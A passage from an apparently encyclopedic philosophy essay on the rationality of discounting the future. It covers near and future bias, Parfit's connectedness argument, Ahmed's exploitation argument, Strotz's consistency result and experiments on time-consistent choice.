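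The Tuesday case shows the same limit. A pain is no better or worse for falling on a Tuesday, so the day seems as neutral a reason for preference as nearness. Someone who would rather have a dental appointment on Tuesday than an equally painful one on Wednesday is not irrational, even if she can't explain her preference. Parfit's man seems irrational because he accepts far more pain just because it falls on a Tuesday. The discounter also accepts a worse outcome because of its date, though the difference is smaller.

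In *A Near‐Term Bias Reconsidered*, Dorsey (2019) accepts Rawls's demand for impartial concern for all parts of one's life but still defends a near-term bias. A mother who loves two children equally, for example, may give a small treat to the child who is with her instead of saving up for a larger one for the child away at school. Her choice doesn't produce the most enjoyment, but it doesn't show that she loves the absent child less. Someone might likewise favour her near future now and then without caring less about her later years.

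A defence that begins from impartial concern handles the Tuesday case better than an appeal to neutral grounds. Parfit's man has no concern at all for his future Tuesdays, so he fails Rawls's demand for equal concern. But the discounter probably fails it too, because its objective gives every later period less weight than the one before, which is hard to see as equal concern. Such a defence can excuse some short-sighted choices, but probably not a short-sighted objective.

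### Preferring pains to be past

Most people also care whether an experience is past or future. In a case from Parfit, a patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. Surgeons perform it without anaesthetic and afterwards give patients a drug that makes them forget it. The nurse knows that he either suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today, but she has to check which. Most people in his place would hope they had already suffered the ten hours, even though that would mean nine more hours of pain in their lives.

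Philosophers call this preference future bias. It also applies to pleasures, which people usually prefer to have in the future rather than the past. Until recently, most philosophers accepted future bias and rejected near bias. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that anyone who rejects near bias should reject future bias too. The argument from arbitrariness suggests why. If the timing of a pain makes no difference to how bad it is, the patient has no more reason to discount yesterday's pain than next year's.

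One reply is that nobody can change the past, so there is no point in worrying about it. Parfit answered with the example of a prisoner who knows he will be tortured later today and can't prevent it. The prisoner still doesn't feel as if the torture were already over. Caring less about the past might still be useful, because worrying about it distracts people from pains they can avoid. But near bias is useful in the same way, since people have less time to deal with pains that are close.

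Another reply is that time passes, so future pains are approaching and past ones are receding. Parfit doubted this because of how people feel about the pains of those they love. He imagined an exile who hears that his mother faces months of agony before she dies, and then learns that she has already suffered them and is dead. Parfit thought the exile would be scarcely less distressed, although he ought to be relieved if the passage of time made past pain unimportant. However, *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* notes that recent experiments found no difference between people's preferences about their own past pains and their preferences about other people's, so the exile's reaction may be less typical than Parfit supposed.

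Greene and Sullivan also argue that future bias leads people to delay good things for no good reason. Suppose a woman can have a massage on Monday or an equally good one on Friday. If she chooses Monday, from Tuesday until Friday she will wish she still had a massage to look forward to. If she chooses Friday, she will never wish that she had chosen Monday. So if she wants to avoid regret, she will wait, although waiting makes the massage no better. Defenders of future bias could reply that the mistake is trying to avoid such regrets, not the bias itself.

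Even if near bias and future bias must be judged alike, both could be rational. Someone certain that the patient can rationally hope for the ten hours yesterday could conclude that Proximus can rationally put off his pain. But Phillips (2021) argues in *Why future-bias isn't rationally evaluable* that future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational. If so, philosophers could criticise near bias without also criticising future bias.

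### Do the two biases have a common cause?

Philosophers who accept future bias but not near bias may be assuming that the two have separate causes. Latham, Miller and Norton (2023) tested this assumption in *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias*. They asked people to imagine a ten-year space voyage with bland food every day except one. In one group, people were told that a machine would serve their favourite meal that day, and in the other, the meal they most disliked. The meal was certain to arrive and the machine would adapt to any change in their tastes, so neither risk nor changing tastes gave them a reason to prefer one date to another.

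Participants chose whether to have the meal tomorrow or in a year, and whether to have it tomorrow or to have had it yesterday. Of 460 recruits, 215 answered every question and passed the comprehension checks.

| Preference | Favourite meal (119 people) | Most disliked meal (96 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Near bias (good meal tomorrow, bad meal in a year) | 57% | 33% |
| The reverse | 24% | 49% |
| No preference between tomorrow and a year | 19% | 18% |
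| Future bias (good meal tomorrow, bad meal yesterday) | 77% | 73% |

People with future bias were also more likely to have near bias. The association was moderate (0.36, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). Latham and colleagues infer that some common factor partly explains both biases. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the biases are equally irrational, but they think anyone who treats them differently should now have to explain why.

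Two later experiments, which Latham and other colleagues report in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, cast doubt on the association. Participants imagined taking a pill that would cause three days of intense pleasure or pain, happiness or sadness, or pleasant or unpleasant smells, tastes and other sensations. They said whether they would prefer the effects tomorrow or in five months, and whether they would prefer them tomorrow or three days ago. The researchers analysed answers from 241 people in one experiment and 503 in the other. The two biases again seemed to be associated, but only because people who had no preference on one question tended to have none on the other. The association disappeared among people who did have preferences.

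In all three experiments, more people wanted an unpleasant experience soon than wanted to put it off. Their answers may combine feelings about waiting with preferences about time, so they don't show that people cared more about the distant future. Parfit gives the example of a painful treatment that would be half as bad if postponed for a year. If it would cause 8 units of pain now, it would cause 4 in a year. A man who discounts by half over a year would count those 4 units as 2, but waiting would also bring a year of dread. If the dread adds more than 6 units, he will have the treatment now, despite his near bias.

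The later paper considers whether the two biases share a fault even if they have different causes. Near bias was more common for pleasant experiences in both experiments. Future bias was more common for unpleasant experiences in the first experiment, but not clearly in the second. Whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant seems irrelevant to how much its timing should matter, so a bias that depends on this looks arbitrary. But if dread causes the difference in near bias, people have a reason for that difference. More than half of the recruits in each study failed the checks or didn't follow the instructions, so the results may not represent people in general.

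### Preferences with mixed motives

Callender, who also defends discount rates that change with delay, objects that the argument from arbitrariness applies to no real person if it condemns only pure time preferences. On this view, nobody has such preferences, because as time passes people also age, their tastes and abilities change, and death comes closer.

Greene replies that the argument is against treating nearness as a reason for a preference, whether or not there are other reasons. If the customer at the fish-and-chip shop says that she likes it because it is cheap and because it might poison her, her first reason is sensible, but it does not make the second one sensible. The risk of poisoning would be a bad reason even if nobody had ever chosen a restaurant solely because of it.

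Greene suggests testing a preference that has several grounds by asking whether it would change if one of them were removed. Suppose an agent is choosing between 10 now and 16 two periods later. It thinks the later reward has a 0.9 chance of surviving each period, and it also multiplies the reward's value by 0.8 per period because it is later. After allowing for risk, the 16 is worth 16 × 0.9² = 12.96, which is more than 10. The further discount reduces this to 12.96 × 0.8² ≈ 8.3, so the agent takes the 10. Nearness decides the choice, so the arbitrariness argument applies even though this is not a pure time preference.

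Greene thinks it plausible that nearness influences real choices in this way, but concedes that psychologists have not proved it. He also allows one possible exception to temporal neutrality, for an agent that lives forever. If such an agent has a bottle of wine that improves every day, it always does better by waiting another day, so it never drinks the wine. A very slight near bias would solve this problem.

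Greene thinks the dispute depends on whether we can criticise what a person prefers, or only inconsistency among her preferences. If Hume is right that we can criticise only inconsistency, he thinks, all near bias is permissible, and otherwise temporal neutrality is the right standard. The second conclusion needs more argument, because Lowry and Peterson criticise the preference for food poisoning and still defend near bias. To defend neutrality, someone who rejects Hume's view must also show that nearness is a bad ground for a preference, and the best evidence for this is that near bias resembles indifference to Tuesdays.

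### Other people's futures

Even if the discounter may take the 10, it may do so only when the benefits are its own. Suppose an uncle can give his niece 10 units now or 16 in two periods. He discounts her benefits at 0.7 per period, as he does his own, and gives her the 10. She loses 6 units because of his impatience, and he loses nothing. Hume would not call the uncle's preference contrary to reason, but he would not call a cruel one that either. Whether the uncle treats his niece fairly is a moral question, which no theory about his own interests can settle.

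If the niece understands the offer and asks for the 10, her uncle may have good reason to respect her wishes, but if she would rather wait, his discount factor is no reason to overrule her. People who are not yet born cannot express a preference. Sidgwick thought that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view", although we can be less sure of affecting the happiness of later people. A person can therefore consistently discount her own future while refusing to discount anyone else's, as Ramsey seems to have done.

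Discounting one's own future may even strengthen other people's moral claims. Sung (2023) argues in *Time Bias and Altruism* that people who do this morally ought to care more about the present well-being of others than about their own well-being beyond a certain point in the future. Suppose a woman gives a stranger's well-being today a tenth of the weight she gives her own, and discounts her own by 5 per cent a year. Her well-being 45 years from now then has a weight of 0.95⁴⁵, or just under a tenth. By her own weights, she should relieve a stranger's suffering now rather than prevent an equal amount of her own in 45 years.

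## Does a weaker tie to one's later self justify discounting?

Critics of near bias say that the date of a benefit is not in itself a reason to care less about it. Someone could accept this and still discount the future if something that does matter tends to weaken with time. Derek Parfit proposed the psychological tie between a person now and the same person later.

Parfit (1973) distinguished two ties between a person and her later self. Connectedness consists of direct links. A woman is connected to herself in twenty years if she will still remember today, carry out a plan she is making now, or keep her present beliefs and character. Connectedness has degrees, because more or fewer of these links may hold. Continuity is a chain of such links. She may forget today completely and still have continuity of memory, if on every day in between she remembers the day before. Parfit defined continuity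 so that it has no degrees, just as a cousin is no less a relative than a brother.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, explains how someone can be continuous with a later self without being strongly connected to it. Two days in a life are strongly connected if the number of direct links between them is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. The woman is strongly connected to herself tomorrow, but probably not to herself in forty years. She is still continuous with herself throughout her life, because a chain of days, each strongly connected to the next, joins her present self to the later one.

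### Parfit's argument

Parfit (1984) holds in *Reasons and Persons* that personal identity is nothing more than physical and psychological continuity, with no "deep further fact" such as a soul. Some philosophers think that, if this is true, nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about their own future. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim. On the Moderate Claim, the psychological ties themselves give people a reason for special concern. He found both claims defensible and knew of no argument that refuted either. Evolution would have produced this concern whether or not it was justified, so the fact that everyone feels it doesn't show that it is.

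The argument for discounting builds on the Moderate Claim. If connectedness is one of a person's reasons to care about her future, and she will be less connected to her later self than to her nearer one, she can rationally care less about the later one.

Connectedness usually weakens over time, but how much it weakens doesn't depend only on how much time passes. Suppose a traveller will sleep for a century and wake with her memories, plans and character intact. Parfit's argument gives her no reason to discount what happens to her then. If instead an illness will destroy most of her memories and change her character tonight, the same argument allows her to care much less about tomorrow. A pure time preference would lead her to discount the time after the century-long sleep heavily and tomorrow very little. The discounter multiplies by 0.7 per period whatever happens to its mind, so Parfit's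 argument would support its weights only if it lost 30 per cent of its remaining ties each period.

Parfit concluded that imprudence, such as neglecting one's old age, is immoral rather than irrational, as Bernard Williams noted in his review of *Reasons and Persons* in the London Review of Books. If a later self is rather like another person, harming it for a small pleasure today is rather like harming someone else.

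### A discount rate that depends on age

Parfit gave no formula for how much concern should fall. The simplest rule, which Ahmed calls simple discounting, weights a later benefit by the share of a person's present mental states that will still be directly connected to her later self when the benefit arrives.

Take a woman who loses 10 per cent of her ties each year until she is 25, while her character and plans are still forming, and 1 per cent a year after that. Suppose also that at any given age all her ties are equally likely to break. The weights she gives to later benefits are then:

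| Delay | At age 15 | At age 20 | At age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 years | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 20 years | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

No single discount factor fits the column for age 15, because the first ten years of delay remove 65 per cent of a benefit's weight and the next ten remove only about a tenth of what is left. The discount for a given delay also changes with her age. Suppose she can have 10 units now or 16 in ten years. At 15 she values the later 16 at 5.6, so she takes the 10. At 40 she values it at 14.5, so she waits for the 16.

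She becomes more patient over the years, but this doesn't make her abandon her plans, because the relative weight she gives to benefits at any two dates stays the same. At both 15 and 25, she gives a benefit at age 35 about 90 per cent as much weight as one at 25.

### Brink's defence of equal concern

Rizzo and Whitman suggest in *Present Bias and Time Preference* that if a distant self is only loosely tied to the present one, discounting its happiness is arguably no more irrational than discounting a stranger's. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, thinks the comparison fails because a person is compensated for sacrifices she makes for her own future. If she gives up 10 units now for 16 later, she receives the 16 herself, but if she gives up 10 so that a stranger can have 16, she gets nothing back. This offers an answer to Parfit's question of why a self-interested person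 may consider who feels a pain but not when.

One objection is that her present self makes the sacrifice and only her later self is compensated. Brink replies that a momentary self does not last long enough to act, let alone be compensated. Longer stretches of a life overlap, so there is no definite answer to which one made the sacrifice. He thinks the agent is the whole person, and that her present self acts for her much as a government acts for a nation.

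Brink also argues directly against discounting for lost connectedness. An addict who gives up his addiction, or a neo-Nazi who becomes tolerant, changes a great deal. If change weakens the reason to care about one's later self, then the more such people would improve, the less reason they have to do it. That seems absurd, since self-improvement is a standard example of prudence.

But Brink then argues that change need not reduce connectedness. Someone who rethinks his priorities and changes career is connected to his later self through the decision that produced the change. This seems right, and it weakens the objection from self-improvement. If the addict's own decision and effort bring about his recovery, many direct links join him to the man who has recovered, so Parfit's argument doesn't justify discounting that man's life very much. The discount would be steep mainly for changes that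 happen to people, such as dementia.

Brink also points out that identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), whereas connectedness is not, so a psychological theory of identity has to use continuity, which doesn't weaken over time. But Parfit's argument concerns what gives people a reason to care about their later selves, and connectedness may provide such a reason even if it doesn't define identity.

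The other reply is that every part of a life is equally part of it. Parfit answered that all the members of a family are equally relatives, yet a man may leave his estate to his children rather than his cousin. Brink says this is the wrong comparison because the estate belongs to one member. He says that if the whole family owned something, it should consider all its members equally.

The disagreement depends on whether the estate is more like the man's or the family's. If a whole person is choosing on behalf of all her years, Brink's equal concern is hard to reject. If she is choosing as the person she is now, closeness to her present self may matter, as it does for the man with the estate. Brink's points about agency support the first view, but they show mainly that people need to cooperate with their later selves, and people also cooperate with colleagues without giving their colleagues'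 interests as much weight as their own.

Parfit complicates the question with the case of a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals, who will inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to treat his older self as someone else if he ever wants it revoked. Brink replies that if the older man were someone else, prudence would never have required concern for him. But if he is the same man, both sets of ideals belong to one life and deserve consideration, provided they are worthwhile. Brink adds that people's choices shape what they come to believe, so the young man has some influence over whether he keeps his ideals.

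### Ahmed's argument from exploitation

Ahmed allows that connectedness may matter, but he argues that anyone who discounts in proportion to it can be led into trades that leave her worse off on some days and better off on none.

The argument depends on some ties breaking faster than others. Suppose half of Alice's present mental states are memories and half are character traits. Each day she loses 50 per cent of the memories and 20 per cent of the traits. Ahmed chose these rates for simplicity and admits that they are far too fast. The share of her present states that survives is then:

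- after one day, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65
- after two days, 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.445
- after three days, 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.3185

Delaying a benefit from the first day to the second multiplies its weight by 0.445 ÷ 0.65, or 0.68, and delaying it from the second to the third multiplies it by 0.72. The further ahead Alice looks, the larger the share of surviving ties that are durable, so each extra day reduces the weight by a smaller proportion. Ahmed proves that this happens for any mixture of ties that break at different constant rates.

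Now suppose Alice expects 100 units of well-being on Wednesday and 100 on Thursday. On Monday, someone offers her 100 more units on Thursday in exchange for 71 of Wednesday's. Thursday is three days away and Wednesday is two, so the extra 100 units are worth about 72 Wednesday units to her. She accepts, which leaves her with 29 units on Wednesday and 200 on Thursday.

On Tuesday, she can trade 101 of Thursday's units for 70 on Wednesday. If the mixture of ties is the same as on Monday, she now values the 101 at only about 69 Wednesday units, so she accepts again. She ends up with 99 units on each day, one fewer than she started with.

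Giving weight to continuity as well still produces the same pattern, because continuity acts like one more tie, which lasts as long as Alice does, added to ties that break sooner. Ahmed also considers weighting later benefits by how confident Alice is that she will be continuous with the person who receives them. This could produce a constant discount rate, but it would be a discount for the risk of not surviving. It would give her no reason to discount a benefit that she is certain she will survive to enjoy.

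The mathematics is sound, but the step from uneven discounting to exploitation assumes that Alice applies the same weights on Tuesday as on Monday, as Ahmed explicitly states. Whether this assumption holds depends on what replaces the states she loses.

If nothing replaces the memories and traits Alice loses, by Tuesday she has lost half her memories but only a fifth of her traits. Traits make up about 62 per cent of her remaining states, so her ties break more slowly than before. She still values a unit on Thursday at 0.72 of one on Wednesday, so the 101 units are worth about 72 to her and she refuses the second trade. Sozou's agent keeps to its plans for a similar reason.

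If Alice forms new memories as fast as she loses old ones, the mixture stays the same and she accepts both trades. This is probably closer to an ordinary adult's life. People forget most of what they saw last week, but they form plenty of new memories this week that will fade just as quickly.

Ahmed thinks it would be odd to avoid the problem by supposing that Alice grows more patient with age, because the length of her past has no obvious bearing on her concern for next week. The woman in the earlier example does have a reason to grow more patient, since her ties break more slowly at 40 than at 15. But Ahmed can reply that Parfit's argument ought to apply to settled periods too. The woman avoids exploitation only because all her ties at a given age are equally likely to break. If her character lasted longer than her everyday memories, as most people's does, she would face the same problem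 as Alice.

Ahmed's argument therefore succeeds against people who discount in strict proportion to connectedness and whose minds keep roughly the same mix of lasting and fleeting states. A follower of Parfit could look for another rule linking concern to connectedness. A rule designed to keep the discount rate constant would avoid the argument, but it would need some other justification.

A follower of Parfit could also deny that the loss proves Alice irrational. On this view, Monday's Alice and Tuesday's Alice are only partly connected, and two people with different priorities can easily make a pair of trades that leaves a third worse off. Ahmed claims only that the loss is a reason to call her preferences irrational.

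### Two theories that start from the present

Parfit was arguing more broadly against the self-interest theory, which says that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for them over their whole life. In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that this theory can be challenged in two ways. Moralists can ask why only the agent's own interests count. Others can ask, as Proximus does, why a person must give equal weight to all times if they need not give equal weight to all people. Parfit develops the second challenge through the present-aim theory, according to which what a person has most reason to do depends on their aims at the time.

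On the simplest version of the present-aim theory, an agent that cares only about now has reason to take the 10 and no reason to wait for the 16. The theory doesn't recommend short-sightedness, though. Someone who now wants a comfortable old age has a reason to save for it, because that is one of her present aims. Parfit preferred a critical version of the theory, which allows that some aims are irrational in themselves. On that version, anyone defending the agent has to show that caring only about now is less arbitrary than indifference to what happens on future Tuesdays.

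In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in separating a person's present from her past and future. He claims that the attitudes she ought to have now do not depend directly on the attitudes she has at other times, and that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

In one argument, Hedden imagines a teletransporter that destroys a woman's body in New York and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden thinks nobody has to settle this to know what the copies ought to believe, because that depends only on their present evidence. If so, the requirements of rationality should not mention personal identity.

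That article is about belief, but Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* extends the view to action. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, what it is rational for a person to do depends partly on her present desires about her future, but not on the desires she will have later. The reviewer discusses a student who wants first to be a doctor, the next day a journalist and then a biologist, and who never finishes a degree. Each choice may suit her desires at the time. The reviewer concludes that Hedden's theory gives no grounds for calling her irrational, and suggests that she may simply be indecisive.

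Similarly, on Hedden's view, an agent that cares only about now breaks no requirement of rationality by ignoring what it will want tomorrow. Nor does it have a special duty to provide for tomorrow's agent just because that agent will be itself. But the view doesn't show that ignoring the future is reasonable. If rationality requires some concern for other people, it presumably requires the same concern for one's later self. And a critic can still call a preference for 10 units now over 16 later arbitrary without comparing the agent's attitudes at different times, because the agent holds that preference at a single moment.

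Podgorski (2016) rejects the view that rationality concerns only single moments, arguing that reasoning takes time and that there are right and wrong ways to do it. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, but only if they derive from more basic requirements on a person at a moment.

### Experiments on the felt connection

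Psychologists have tested whether people who feel less connected to their later selves are less patient. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) measured this sense of connection and also tried to change it. In one study, students read a passage that described graduation as either a small change or a major one. According to Columbia Business School's *How Connection to Future Self Impacts Financial Decision Making*, those who read about a major change were much more likely to choose a $120 gift certificate in the next week over one worth up to $240 in a year. In another study, people rated their connection to their future selves and chose between gift cards three weeks later. Those who had felt more connected were more willing to wait for a larger card.

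Other researchers have found similar effects. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, counted 11 experiments that tried to strengthen people's connection to the future or to their future selves. Ten of them reduced discounting, but the methods varied widely. In one experiment, people who wanted to lose weight saw a slimmer version of themselves in virtual reality. They discounted less afterwards and ate less ice cream, but the image may have worked by reminding them of their goal.

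The pilot study *Virtual reality intervention effects on future self-continuity and delayed reward preference* measured discounting in 21 people recovering from substance use disorders, before and after a virtual reality session. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no discounting, their average rose from 0.26 to 0.36. They also felt more connected to their future selves. The study was small and simply compared results before and after the session, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from knowing what the researchers hoped to find.

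It is also hard to change the felt connection without changing anything else. *Looking Back From the Future* notes that researchers often study this connection in three parts: how similar or connected people feel to their future selves, how much they like those selves and how vividly they imagine them. If imagining their future selves more vividly makes people more patient, the experiment has corrected a failure of imagination, the kind of defect that Pigou and Ramsey blamed for impatience.

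The texts used in such experiments can also change what people expect. In *The effect of future self-continuity on intertemporal decision making*, some participants read that personality and values stay much the same through life, and others read that these traits change a lot. Someone who expects her tastes to change has reason to doubt that she will enjoy a reward in ten years, even if she gives every year equal weight. Some of the impatience in these studies may therefore be as-if discounting.

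Even a perfectly controlled experiment would explain why people discount, but it would not justify their doing so. Parfit's argument depends on how many ties will actually survive, and reading a passage about graduation changes only how many a student thinks will survive. Graduation would change both groups of students by about the same amount, whichever passage they read. People also don't judge these ties simply by counting what stays the same. Urminsky and Bartels report that how much someone's features overlap at two times is not always the best predictor of whether people see a continuous person.

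Something can also cause a preference without being a good reason for it. A sugary drink made the fasting participants in Fung's experiment give up waiting sooner, but that doesn't mean they had less reason to wait. If Parfit is right about what matters, a student who correctly expects to lose most of her ties to her later self has a reason to take the $120, but if Brink is right, that expectation only explains why she wants to take it.

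## Does consistency over time rule out short-sighted objectives?

In Ahmed's example, Alice lost out because on Tuesday she wanted to undo the trade she had made on Monday. Economists usually object to discounting only when it leads people to abandon their own plans in this way. Strotz (1955) set this standard in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* by asking when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will still follow it.

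### Strotz's result

Strotz imagined a person dividing a fixed stock of goods over a period of time. The person knows for certain what he will have and what he will want. He values a plan by multiplying the utility at each date by a weight that depends only on how far the date is from the present, then adding up the results. The calendar date can affect how much he enjoys something, such as champagne on his birthday, but it doesn't affect the weight.

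Strotz proved that such a person is sure to keep to his plans only if he discounts at a constant rate, so that D(t) = δ^t. Two rewards are enough to show why. Suppose an agent can have x units on one day or a larger amount, y, the next day. When the first reward is n days away, the agent compares x × D(n) with y × D(n + 1), so it prefers the smaller reward if

x/y > D(n + 1)/D(n)

As the days pass, n falls. If the ratio on the right is 0.5 at one distance and 0.9 at another, the agent will rank 70 units and 100 units differently at those two distances, because 70/100 lies between the ratios. To rule out every such switch, the ratio must have the same value, δ, at all distances. Since D(0) = 1, it follows that D(1) = δ, D(2) = δ² and so on.

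The table compares a hyperbolic discounter, with D(t) = 1/(1 + t), and an exponential discounter, with δ = 0.5. Each chooses between 100 units on one day and 150 units the next.

| Days until the 100 is due | Hyperbolic: value of 100 | Hyperbolic: value of 150 | Exponential: value of 100 | Exponential: value of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 25 | 18.75 |
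| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 150, then takes the 100 when it falls due. The exponential discounter prefers the 100 however far away the two rewards are. It is so impatient that it would trade 1,000 units due in ten days for one unit today, but it never changes its mind. Callender points out that exponential discounters can stick to plans that lead to certain ruin. So requiring consistency over time does not, by itself, rule out short-sighted objectives.

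### Naive and sophisticated agents

Strotz distinguished people who don't realise that they will abandon their plans from people who do. Economists now call them naive and sophisticated.

Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, gives the example of a hyperbolic discounter who dislikes cleaning gutters. If her discount function is D(t) = 1/(1 + t), with t in days, cleaning them today seems twice as bad as cleaning them tomorrow, but she hardly cares whether she does it in 365 days or 366. Suppose the job takes 10 units of effort today and grows by a fifth each day. She counts tomorrow's 12 units as 6, so she puts the job off. If she is naive, she expects to do it soon, but she makes the same calculation every morning. After 20 days the job takes 383 units. Even at the start, she would have counted those as 18, which is worse than the 10 units needed to do the job at once.

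An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.5 would put off the job too, but it would never have planned to do it.

A sophisticated agent can try to commit itself in advance. Strotz's epigraph is the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to ignore him if he begs for release. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, even though he earned less interest that way. Ten days ahead, the hyperbolic discounter in the table values the 150 at 3.4 units more than the 100, so it would give up as much as 3.4 units to have the 100 withdrawn.

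A sophisticated agent that cannot commit itself can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, which Strotz called "consistent planning". This does not always make it more patient. Suppose that two days before the 100 is due, somebody offers the hyperbolic discounter 35 units immediately to give up both rewards. A naive agent refuses because it expects to wait for the 150, which it values at 37.5, but two days later it takes the 100. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the 100, which it values at only 33.3, so it accepts the 35. It gets what it prefers at the time of the offer, but ends up with about a third as much as the naive agent.

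Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who disagrees with his later self, as long as he takes the disagreement into account. Strotz suspected that most people are born with discount functions that overvalue immediate pleasures, and that parents and society teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

### How a trader could exploit the reversals

Later economists treated constant discounting as a requirement of rationality, largely because someone could profit from an agent that changes its mind. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter owns a ticket for 100 units on day 10, and a trader owns a ticket for 150 units on day 11.

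1. On day 0, the trader offers to swap tickets for a fee of 2 units. The agent values the 150 at 12.5 and the 100 at 9.1, so it pays.
2. On day 10, the trader offers to swap back for 20 units. The agent can now have 100 at once, less the fee, which leaves 80. It values tomorrow's 150 at only 75, so it pays again.

The agent ends up with its original ticket after paying 22 units. It is worse off on days 0 and 10 and no better off on any other day.

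The scheme works only on a naive agent. A sophisticated one would foresee the second trade and refuse the first, because paying 2 units now to end up with 80 on day 10 is worse than keeping the 100. The agent must also be free to trade on both days and must always discount from the current day. The trader has to know roughly when the agent will switch and how much it will pay.

The exponential discounter would refuse the first swap at any price. A trader could still make a large profit by buying its future income for very little, but that wouldn't show any inconsistency, because the agent would get something earlier that it preferred, and would prefer it at every point before the payment.

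### When is a reversal a change of mind?

Most experiments on discounting ask people all the questions in one session. Someone might prefer $100 now to $110 in a week, but $110 in five weeks to $100 in four weeks. Psychologists often call this a preference reversal, although the person has not changed her mind, because the two preferences are about different pairs of payments.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse. They can be explained with three questions about the 100 and the 150:

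- **Question A**, asked on day 0: 100 today or 150 tomorrow?
- **Question B**, also asked on day 0: 100 on day 10 or 150 on day 11?
- **Question C**, asked on day 10: 100 today or 150 tomorrow?

Stationarity requires the same answer to A and B, so moving both rewards further away makes no difference. Time invariance requires the same answer to A and C, so the calendar date makes no difference. Time consistency requires the same answer to B and C, which are about the same two rewards on the same two dates. Any two of these conditions imply the third.

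| Agent | A | B | C | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter (δ = 0.5) | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Hyperbolic discounter | 100 | 150 | 100 | Stationarity, time consistency |
| Sozou's agent, unsure of a constant risk | 100 | 150 | 150 | Stationarity, time invariance |
| Patient agent that unexpectedly needs cash on day 10 | 150 | 150 | 100 | Time invariance, time consistency |

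Only a difference between B and C counts as a change of mind. The hyperbolic discounter and Sozou's agent give the same answers on day 0, so an experiment that ends that day cannot show which will abandon the plan. It would also fail to identify the agent that later runs short of cash.

Halevy put questions like these to students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 immediately and various amounts a week later, then between $100 in four weeks and various amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later they chose again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 51 violated stationarity, but 15 of them were time consistent. Another 25 gave stationary answers but were time inconsistent, bringing the total who were time inconsistent to 61. Judging time consistency from the first session alone would therefore have misclassified 40 students. Only 3 of the 117 showed the hyperbolic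 discounter's full pattern.

In these counts, even a one-dollar change qualifies as a change of preference. Ignoring differences that small raises the share of time-consistent students from 48 to 60 per cent. The stakes and delays were also modest, so the figures don't show how often people abandon plans about careers or pensions.

Many changes of mind probably had ordinary causes, such as a shortage of cash. In Halevy's study, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one occasion, but only 4 of them were equally impatient on both, as one would expect if some were short of cash. Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2015), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, conclude that where people have trouble getting cash, researchers cannot identify hyperbolic discounting from failures of stationarity or time consistency alone. Callender reports that in their study in rural Nigeria,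 people who were stationary but time inconsistent tended to have had unexpected falls in income.

A person who changes a plan because her income has fallen has learned something new, so the change isn't evidence that her objective is inconsistent. An observer can find a fault in the objective only if she answers B and C differently while her knowledge, tastes and needs stay the same.

### Callender's defence of non-constant discounting

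In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender argues that non-constant discounting is often rational. He starts with stationarity, because standard derivations of exponential discounting rely on it. Stationarity has little appeal as a rule of reason. Someone may prefer eating fish, then vegetables, then fish over three days to eating vegetables, then fish, then vegetables. But if she has to eat fish the day before, she may prefer the second sequence, to avoid fish two days in a row. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

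Callender constructs the best case he can for stationarity by deriving it from time consistency and time invariance. He supports time consistency with the threat of exploitation, and time invariance with the argument from arbitrariness, since a date alone does not seem to be a reason for a preference. He then criticizes both arguments.

He argues that exploitation is usually only a possibility. People rarely meet a trader who knows when they will change their minds and at what price. Some non-constant discounters may never change their minds. For example, someone who gives three long periods weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 differs from an exponential discounter only in the last weight, which would otherwise be 0.25. The difference may not matter in a lifetime, and if it does, there may be no offer that exposes it.

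Callender also doubts that people should always honour their earlier preferences. If a man buys a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago, his loyalty to his former taste seems strange rather than rational. People learn, forget and acquire new values, and their earlier selves may not have predicted any of these changes.

He objects to time invariance because real people always have other reasons to care about dates, so a rule about pure time preferences gives them little guidance. Greene tried to answer this objection.

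Constant discounting doesn't prevent regret, either. Suppose a steep exponential discounter with a daily δ of 0.5 spends a fortune over a weekend. On Monday, the formula would give Sunday's pleasures twice the weight of Monday's, and the weight would double again for each earlier day. But real people tend to care less about pleasures once they are over, so they may regret spending the money.

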